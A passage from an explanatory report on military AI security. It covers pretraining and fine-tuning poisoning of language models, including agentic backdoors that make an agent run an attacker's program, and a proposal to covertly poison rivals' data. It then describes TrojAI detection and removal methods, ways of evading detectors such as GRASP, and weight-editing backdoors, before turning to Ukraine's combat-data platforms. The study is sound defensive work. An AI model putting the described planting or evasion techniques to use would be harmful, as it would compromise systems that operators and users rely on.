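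The poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor. After a trigger phrase, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, and otherwise to write normally. The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. Readers would notice the damage once the trigger raised perplexity by about 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100.

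The table shows how small a share of the text 250 poisoned documents made up. For comparison, the last column gives the number of poisoned documents an attacker would need to supply 0.1 percent of the text, the share an earlier study assumed. That number is calculated from the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
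|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

This is probably because two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model sees more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn. If Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13 percent is right, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training text. They think an attacker could do this with automated posting.

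Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This may matter more for a military that adapts a commercial model with examples from contractors, because one dishonest worker could write a few hundred of them.

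The pretraining experiment showed that 250 documents could make a model produce gibberish, but not that they could make it misjudge the range of a missile or leave a unit out of a summary. An analyst would notice gibberish and stop using the answer. An opponent could still make a model useless on one subject by choosing as the trigger a name that users cannot avoid typing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones.

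The number may also depend on how long training lasts. Each of the main models received about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train commercial models for much longer. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with its size. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

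### Whether planted behaviour survives post-training

Two studies from 2026 tested this, and their results differ. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour than gibberish. They poisoned 0.1 percent of three models' pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program that the attacker controlled.

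Each trigger was either ordinary text that a user's own request might contain or an unusual string that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent, for instance on a web page. The table gives the percentage of test requests on which the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Unusual string as trigger |
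|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Standard tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on them, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command.

Counting 32 attempts as one makes the attack look stronger than it would on a single request. If every request were equally vulnerable, a 92.7 percent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would mean about an 8 percent chance on each. That would still be serious on a platform with millions of users, where the same trigger might come up many times a day.

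The attack also needed far more text than the gibberish attack did. In this study, 0.1 percent of the pretraining text was about 500,000 documents of the length used. When the team planted only 2,500, the unusual string worked on 1.4 percent of requests, though this was a single training run and the team describes its results as noisy. Those 2,500 short documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer ones that had reliably produced gibberish. A complicated behaviour therefore seems to need much more poisoned text than a simple one, at least if the attacker wants it to work often.

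Poisoning was more successful in larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable. However, they trained all three models on the same amount of text, whereas commercial developers usually train larger models on more. The trend might be weaker if the amount of clean text also increased with model size while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same.

Graf and colleagues tested a subtler attack, which slants a model's opinions without a trigger. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave the favourable statement a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After post-training on clean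 data, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 percent. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the slant, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

The hidden command survived better in larger models, while the slanted opinion survived worse. One plausible explanation is that post-training corrects a general slant through constant practice on ordinary questions, but doesn't correct the response to the trigger because the trigger never appears in that practice. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

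A slanted assessment is probably a greater worry for an intelligence analyst than a strange command, which is at least visible in a computer's records. The evidence that web poisoning can produce a lasting slant is weak so far. But the companies in the test are famous, and the clean text presumably contained a great deal about them. The web might have only a few pages about a little-known militia or a new type of radar, and neither study tested a subject like that. None of these pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

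A military can guard against a hidden command without the supplier's help. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation, limiting what they may do and asking a person to approve risky actions. Each approval uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save. These measures would not catch a slanted answer, because it requires no action from the agent.

Filtering the pretraining text is up to the supplier. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously. This would also discard genuine information, some of it from places where few people publish anything else. If a few hundred documents are enough to tamper with a model, a filter would have to be nearly perfect, which is one reason to try to detect tampering in the finished model instead.

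### The Pravda network and live search

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were awkward to use and drew few readers, so the group suggested that they might be meant for the programs that collect text for AI models.

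In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. It tested them on 15 false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims about 33 percent of the time. Some questions were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it, so the 33 percent figure does not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter the network's claims.

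Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put their own questions to four chatbots. About 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mainly on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, which they call data voids. They saw this as a sign of missing information rather than successful manipulation.

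Neither study shows that the network changed what a model learned in training. Many chatbots search the web when asked a question and add the pages they find to the model's input, so the model can repeat a false claim that was not in its training data. Seven of the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited specific Pravda articles as sources, which suggests they found them through a search.

A tester can check whether a false claim came from search results or from training by asking the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search results. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, though possibly from one of the many places it appeared besides the planted text. The source matters because an operator can block a website from search results in minutes, but removing a claim from a model may require more training, which the supplier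 would have to do.

The military's use of web search has the same weakness. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against stored Google search results to reduce errors, and some service members feared that these results could corrupt its answers. Both studies of the Pravda network came out before GenAI.mil opened, so they did not test its models. But military users often ask about obscure places and units, and a search on those subjects is likely to find few reliable pages.

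Restricting a chatbot to approved documents stops text planted on the web from reaching it by this route. MeriTalk reports that the Army's Staff Sgt. Star, which helps recruiters with questions about rules and waivers, draws on a selected collection of Army guidance. This suits recruiting rules, which the Army writes itself, but would work less well for an analyst following a crisis, because the newest information may exist only on the open web.

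### The argument for separate military models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models altogether. They are mainly concerned with intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Companies build military versions by further training commercial models on military data, so opponents can study the underlying commercial model, as Feldman and colleagues also warned. Keeping the model's weights secret does not prevent this, because attackers can use its answers to train a copy.

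They also object to the personal information in commercial training data, which can help any user of the model, including an opponent, find and follow people. They argue that a model built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general one, because neural networks cannot solve tasks unlike anything in their training data.

The Pentagon, by contrast, describes its buying strategy as "commercial-first", Edwards reports, and Stanley told a September 2026 event that the department wanted to harness American companies' commercial dominance. The case for buying commercial models is that their developers spread the cost of training over a huge number of customers and improve the models every few months, whereas a force that built its own would have to pay for all of that itself.

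The amount of text required is another obstacle to building a separate military model. Carlini and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens of text. An armed force is unlikely to hold that much suitable writing, so its own general-purpose model would still have to learn mostly from the web and could inherit the same planted text as a commercial one.

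Separation would therefore protect a model better against opponents who study it than against those who poison its training data. Opponents could not send questions to a model that runs only on military networks, or practise attacks on an identical copy. To reduce poisoning as well, the force would have to select its web text more carefully than commercial developers do and accept a smaller collection. That is more realistic for a narrow model, such as one that finds aircraft in satellite images, than for one that must discuss any subject.

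Using several suppliers is a cheaper precaution. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid depending on a single supplier. Staff could put an important question to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok and compare the answers, which might expose a fault in one of them. This would help less against text planted on the web, because all three may have learned from the same pages.

The value of keeping military models separate from commercial ones depends on the task. A planted falsehood does little harm in a travel form, and commercial models save a lot of time on such work. Khlaaf and colleagues worry about decisions that kill people, where a rare error can outweigh any time saved. A force could use commercial models for paperwork and separate ones for targeting, but it would have to keep the two apart as use of the commercial models spreads. Stanley has said that the Pentagon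 wants GenAI.mil to operate at higher classification levels and already uses commercial AI to improve intelligence work.

### A proposal to poison rivals' data

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI. A Chinese or Russian drone might then misidentify American vehicles. Conti thought that using an agent inside a foreign laboratory or contractor would be the most effective method, but also the riskiest.

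The proposed legal basis is Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action. This means activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the United States acknowledging its role. Conti argues that data poisoning fits this definition and could take place in peacetime. The president must approve each covert operation in a formal finding and notify Congress. The law of armed conflict would not bind these operations outside a war, but Conti recommends following its principles, for example by corrupting a model that identifies military vehicles and leaving civilian systems alone.

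Conti acknowledges that rivals could do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. If a system poisoned by the United States killed civilians, the rival using it could also blame Washington. Text planted on the open web to mislead a Chinese model could end up in the training data of the American models on GenAI.mil, but targeting a particular laboratory, as Conti prefers, avoids this problem.

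## The TrojAI programme and the search for tampering in finished models

A military targeted by an operation like the one Conti proposes might have only the finished model to examine. Suppliers often keep their training data secret, and a public model may come with no record of what it was trained on. As in the road-sign example, ordinary tests would probably not reveal a backdoor.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up the TrojAI programme to find out whether a buyer could detect tampering in a finished model. The programme began work in 2020, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors, because throwing away an expensive model is often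 impractical. Searching a dataset for poisoned examples, as Dey and Islam did with labels, was largely outside the programme's scope.

### How the competition worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models for the competition, about half of them with backdoors. Each round covered one kind of task, and most had three sets of models. Research teams could download the training set, in which the models with backdoors were labelled. They never saw the test set. They sent their detection programs to NIST, which ran them on the test models using machines with no internet connection and returned a score. Because teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, they could tune a detector to the test set, so NIST kept a third set to check for this.

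The first round supplied 1,000 training models. Some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one backdoored model, which is closer to a real buyer's position.

The early rounds used traffic sign classifiers, and the trigger was either a coloured polygon or a colour filter over the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign or in one position. Later rounds covered object detectors, language software, malware detectors, agents that navigate simulated worlds, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one object detector, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still find the others, which is the effect an army would want for a vehicle.

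A detector had to give the probability p that a model had a backdoor. NIST first scored this by cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and lower scores are better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. For a clean model, an answer of 0.9 scores 2.3 and an answer of 1 scores infinity. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without improving their detectors.

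NIST therefore switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Searching for the trigger

One of the two main methods, trigger inversion, works backwards from a wrong answer to the pattern that causes it. For an image classifier, a basic version has four steps:

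1. The tester takes some clean pictures and chooses a possible target answer, such as "speed limit sign".
2. The tester lays a pattern over all the pictures and uses the gradient, as in an adversarial attack, to work out how to change the pattern so that the model gives the target answer more often.
3. The tester repeats this many times, with a penalty for large patterns, to find the smallest one that works.
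4. The tester does the same for the other possible answers. If one of them needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model may have a backdoor that leads to it.

In steps 2 and 3, the tester is minimising this quantity:

average of J(f((1 − m)·x + m·δ), t) + λ|m|

Here x is a clean picture, f the model, t the target answer and J the model's error relative to that target. The mask m sets which pixels the pattern covers, δ sets the pattern's colours, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises larger patterns.

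The search can take a long time because a trigger may work only on one kind of sign. The tester then has to try pairing each correct label with each wrong one, which means 9,900 searches for 100 kinds of sign. A team at Purdue University cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent by working on one candidate at a time and favouring those whose patterns were shrinking fastest. For object detectors, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, against a time limit of 10 minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds by dropping the less promising parts of the search early.

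Clean models can also have small patterns that force a wrong answer. The Purdue team gives the example of two men, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. A patch showing Brian's nose would make any face recogniser identify Alex as Brian, even if nobody had tampered with the model. To reduce false alarms from such patterns, the team checks whether a pattern changes only the features that normally distinguish the two classes.

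Text is harder to search because a word cannot change gradually into another. The Purdue team's PICCOLO therefore temporarily replaces each word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The tester can adjust these probabilities gradually, then see which words have become most likely. PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9 on language classifiers.

### Classifying models by their weights

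The other main method, weight analysis, examines a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the model. The tester collects models known to be clean or backdoored and calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average, the spread and the largest values. The tester then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, and applies it to the suspect model.

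This can work because a backdoor changes what a network has to learn. A network with a trigger for "speed limit sign" must give that answer for almost any picture containing the trigger, as well as for real speed limit signs. A team at the University of California San Diego found that, as a result, the last-layer weights leading to the target answer tend to have an unusually large sum.

Comparing models weight by weight is difficult because two networks can behave identically with their neurons in different orders. One remedy is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. On small networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one group of traffic-sign models adapted from pre-trained networks, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because sorting discarded useful information about each weight's position.

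When a model has been adapted from another, the tester can subtract the original's weights and study only what changed. This method would suit a military that receives a contractor's version of a well-known public model. It would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

Weight analysis is usually fast, but it needs example models and becomes less reliable as models grow, because a backdoor in a large network can be spread across more weights, and each needs to change less. It also gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor, while trigger inversion produces a pattern that the buyer can try on new pictures.

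### Results by type of model

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means the results tables used here have no figure.

| Type of model | Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
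| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Classifiers of sentiment in text | March 2021 | 0.95 | – |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 0.92 | – |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Navigating agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
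| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis depends heavily on familiar examples. In the August 2022 round, which used two network designs and one dataset, weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. In the February 2023 round, which used more designs and datasets, it did much worse than trigger inversion.

NIST found a similar weakness when it took detectors from three image rounds and tested them on models from the other two rounds. Most did worse outside their own round, though one group's detectors generalised better as the programme went on. NIST saw little sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test models.

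The perfect score on large language models comes from a round with only 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But these backdoors were unusually easy to find, because each trigger produced a fixed reply and the models had memorised the trigger phrases. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

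The Purdue team's winning method, BAIT, searches for the hidden reply rather than the trigger. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow.

The evaluators also developed backdoors without a fixed reply. One made the model answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product, with the advertisement adapted to the question. In the October 2024 round, the detectors' AUC was below 0.6 on 136 test models trained to follow instructions, little better than guessing. A backdoor that slanted the last paragraph of an intelligence summary would be more like the advertisement than the fixed reply.

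Another experiment suggests that testers who know a backdoor's trigger can detect when it is active from a language model's internal signals. Researchers fed text with and without the trigger into 40 models with fixed replies and compared these signals. A simple test on the signals usually recognised an active backdoor, with a median AUC of 0.993, and its performance levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers. A buyer does not know the trigger, so cannot prepare the examples this test needs.

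### What an alarm means when tampering is rare

About half the models in the competition had backdoors, but a buyer would expect far fewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 model in 1,000 is tampered with, and that a detector catches 90 percent of tampered models and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with and the detector catches 90 of them. It also gives 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are real is:

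90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8 percent

The same detector would look much better in a competition:

| Share of models tampered with | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

A buyer who rejected every model that set off an alarm would therefore throw away about 55 good models for each bad one. The detector is more useful when the buyer already has some reason to suspect the supplier. If a model passes the test, the chance that it was tampered with falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

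If 1 in 1,000 models had been tampered with, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent for half the alarms to be real. Measuring a rate that low would take thousands of clean models, but the largest test set in TrojAI had 504 models in total.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same invented error rates, about 24 percent of the models that failed both tests would have been tampered with. One of the TrojAI teams suggests a quick weight analysis followed by trigger inversion on the suspicious models. Both methods could still flag the same clean model, because clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". The link between vehicles and background in MSTAR is a similar fault, and an opponent could exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it.

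An analyst might also struggle to judge a recovered trigger by eye. In a separate contest, 100 people chose from eight options to identify triggers that one method had reconstructed. They recognised a fork 85 percent of the time but elephant skin only 5 percent, which is worse than guessing.

### Removing a backdoor

A buyer could skip detection and treat every model as if it had a backdoor. TrojAI scored such treatments by a measure called fidelity:

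fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the backdoor's success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A treatment that halved the backdoor's success rate and reduced accuracy by a tenth would score 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45.

In the image round, a team led by the research institute SRI compared simple pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights, with two methods of its own. Both of SRI's methods check the network's internal signals for each new picture against its signals for 300 reference pictures. One rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the signals.

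| Treatment | Backdoor still works | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean pictures | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters most to a buyer who treats every model, since nearly all of them will be clean. After pruning, clean models were right only about half the time. Correcting the signals did much better, but the team had trained its method on 288 traffic-sign models, half of them with backdoors, and a military would need a similar collection for its own kind of model. The reference pictures also matter, since in another test the backdoor worked 18 percent of the time with pictures from the right source and 29 percent with pictures from elsewhere.

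Other treatments retrain the model. One, called SEAM, first trains it on clean pictures with random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. It then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled pictures. Removal is easier if the tester has recovered the trigger. The Purdue team used recovered triggers to reduce the success rate of backdoors in language classifiers from 98.7 to 5.8 percent.

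Backdoors were again harder to remove from large language models. NIST measured the models' general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The entry with the best fidelity left the backdoors working 66 percent of the time, with an average exam score of 58 percent. Another entry cut the backdoors' success to about 41 percent, but the exam score fell to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

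### Whether a state would build similar backdoors

There is no known state-made backdoor to compare with the ones in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that tests of models from public repositories with TrojAI's methods have found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. They warn against taking this as a guarantee of safety. The tests are also weak evidence about whether a capable state has planted backdoors, because the detectors were trained on backdoors made by researchers and might miss a different kind.

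Several features of the competition probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. For the April 2024 language round, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if its trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. A state might accept a much lower success rate if many people used the model or the trigger could appear many times. A less reliable backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples and may be harder to detect.

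An attacker can also design a backdoor to escape a particular detector. TrojAI researchers at Indiana University did this with GRASP, a way of training backdoors that gradient-based trigger inversion fails to find. NIST released many of the competition's models to encourage research, and some teams published their detectors. A state could use both to adjust a backdoor until the detectors missed it.

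Some attacks do not involve the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a technique that plants a backdoor by editing a language model's weights directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. An insider at a supplier could do this after training. Other researchers have used a whole subject, such as computer science, as the trigger, so there is no single phrase for a tester to recover.

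The evaluators tried to make some triggers realistic. An enemy usually cannot alter the signal between a sensor and a model, so in one simulated world the trigger was a natural but rare arrangement of obstacles. In another, it was a group of moving objects that kept fixed positions around the agent, such as on either side or behind it. A state attacking a military vision model would face the same limit, so it might choose a trigger that its forces could easily produce in the field, such as the netting in the earlier example of mislabelled launchers.

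Reese and colleagues recommend combining inspection with other protections, including records of where data and models came from, filters on inputs and monitoring during use. They also want organisations to have a certification body or a dedicated red team, which attacks a system as an opponent would, to test models before critical use.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has funded related research on defences against adversarial examples and poisoned data through its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began around 2020. The programme also produced public software, including a test platform called Armory, that lets developers try attacks and defences on their own models.

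A defence that works on a test platform may not work in a vehicle. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete systems under more realistic conditions. DARPA considers the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown", and lists data poisoning, physical patches and model theft among the attacks that nobody has demonstrated in operational settings.

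SABER is to build a red team for military AI that can serve as an example for others. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm. An adversary might, for example, break into a network to replace a model and then use a physical trigger in the field. TrojAI examined models separately from the systems around them, so it could not show how easily an adversary could carry out both steps, or whether a crew would notice.

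According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the plan began with four months of preparation. A nine-month stage would follow, with repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles and four exercises to set baseline measures for attackers and defenders.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER. Work was still starting in May 2026, when the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract under the programme. Kitware will develop protections and evaluation tools for ground and air systems and take part in field tests.

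## Ukraine's platforms for sharing combat data without handing it over

Most armed forces have few recent pictures of the enemy equipment they want their models to recognise. Ukraine has many, because its drones have filmed the war since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and allied governments and companies want to train on the footage. Ukraine wants their help, but sharing the footage is risky. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), a developer of drones for the National Guard who goes by Walrus warns that such images could reveal where units operate, what tactics they use and how they choose targets. The government has therefore set up platforms where other organisations can train models without taking the images away.

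### How Ukraine collected and labelled its footage

According to Euromaidan Press, more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, recording many terabytes of footage a day. Crews and their commanders first wanted the video for immediate use. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, began as a way to give the military one screen showing footage from all nearby drone crews, according to Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*. Its makers later realised that the recordings could train AI. Hunder (2024) reported for Reuters in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* that OCHI had gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 crews.

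The Defence Ministry has its own collection, which comes mostly from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* puts it at 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones. The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. If there were 50,000 flights, the collection would average 100 frames from each, which gives a model far more variety than the same number of frames from continuous video, about 46 hours at 30 frames a second.

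The ministry does not say who labelled the frames, but one possible source of labels is Ukraine's points system for drone units. *What Ukraine's Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access* (Lehrer, 2026) describes how units upload videos of their strikes and earn points once the videos are verified. Units with more points get better equipment sooner. Verification means that someone has already confirmed that the object in the video was, say, a T-72 tank. If the ministry reuses these confirmations as labels, it gets them with little extra work, but the data will contain more of whatever earns the most points.

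According to the ministry, a system trained on its collection detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. UNITED24 Media gives a figure of roughly 50,000, perhaps from an earlier date. The 70 percent is hard to interpret because it depends on how the ministry counted the targets. If people counted them by watching the video, the total omits any vehicle hidden well enough that both the people and the software missed it. The ministry also gives no false alarm rate.

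### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine has two platforms that people often confuse, according to *Battlefield Data for AI*, an article by the chief executive of Pangeanic, a company that sells data for AI. One of them, Brave1 Dataroom, opened on 20 January 2026 (Lunden, 2026, *Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI "Dataroom"*). Brave1 is the government's defence innovation programme, and the Dataroom runs on software from Palantir, a US data analytics company that has worked in Ukraine since 2022.

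The Dataroom's first purpose was to help developers build drones that find and intercept other drones. Its visual and thermal images of aerial targets come from material that service members collected, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, which should leave fewer gaps in what a model learns. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

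The team that developed DELTA also built Avengers Labs, which the British government calls Avengers AI Labs. The platform lets companies use the 5 million frames from DELTA and elsewhere. The government set the rules for access in Resolution 310 on 12 March 2026, and the prime minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, said manufacturers would be able to train models without direct access to sensitive databases, Interfax-Ukraine reported. According to sud.ua's *Кабмін запустив експеримент із розвитку військових технологій на основі штучного інтелекту*, the arrangement is a two-year experiment, after which the ministry must report the results and propose any changes to the law.

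According to ministry figures reported in LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs by late September, and three products developed with it were in use at the front.

Britain became the first foreign partner under an agreement that President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. On 25 September the British defence ministry invited companies to compete for up to 12 places to develop models that help drones keep working when their connection to operators or satellite navigation is poor. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s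 deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but had never given them access to the platform itself.

Britain may use the data for more than drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using it for decision support and identifying targets. One of the first projects under the agreement uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect British bases from spies and protesters.

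*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as a source of strategic leverage for Kyiv. That gives Ukraine another reason not to hand out copies. An ally with the whole collection would have less reason to offer anything for it, although it would still need Ukraine for newer footage.

### Enabled Intelligence's half a million hours

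Companies can also get Ukrainian combat footage from a US supplier. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, the labelling company that holds the Sequoia contract, added more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war to its dataset library. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), the labels cover airborne objects, vehicle types and ground activity. The company also expects commercial customers, for example in drone delivery.

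The company has published little about how it controls access. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that the footage was available to "approved users" in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, but did not identify the source of the footage or the company's defence customers. It is not publicly known who approves the users, what they must promise, or whether they receive copies. If they do, a breach of any one user's computers could leak the footage, and the company could not recall it.

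At 30 frames a second, the collection's 500,000 hours of video contain 54 billion frames. Labelling just one frame per second would mean labelling 1.8 billion images, which would take one person 14,400 years at 500 images a day, 250 days a year. Software must therefore have done most of the labelling, perhaps by carrying labels from one frame to the next, unless people labelled only a small part of the video. Kant says the labels have been validated, but a mistake that software copies through a long clip can affect thousands of frames.

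| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs | Enabled Intelligence's footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Brave1, with Palantir's software | Ukraine's Defence Ministry | A US company |
| Contents | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets | Over 5 million labelled frames of ground and aerial targets | Over 500,000 hours of labelled drone video |
| Users | Over 100 Ukrainian companies | Over 30 Ukrainian companies, with up to 12 British ones to join | Approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries |
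| Form of access | Training in a secure environment | Training in a secure environment, with no downloads | Not disclosed |

### How companies train on data they cannot take away

Avengers Labs is a controlled-access platform, a system in which outsiders train models on data that they may not copy out. The process has six steps:

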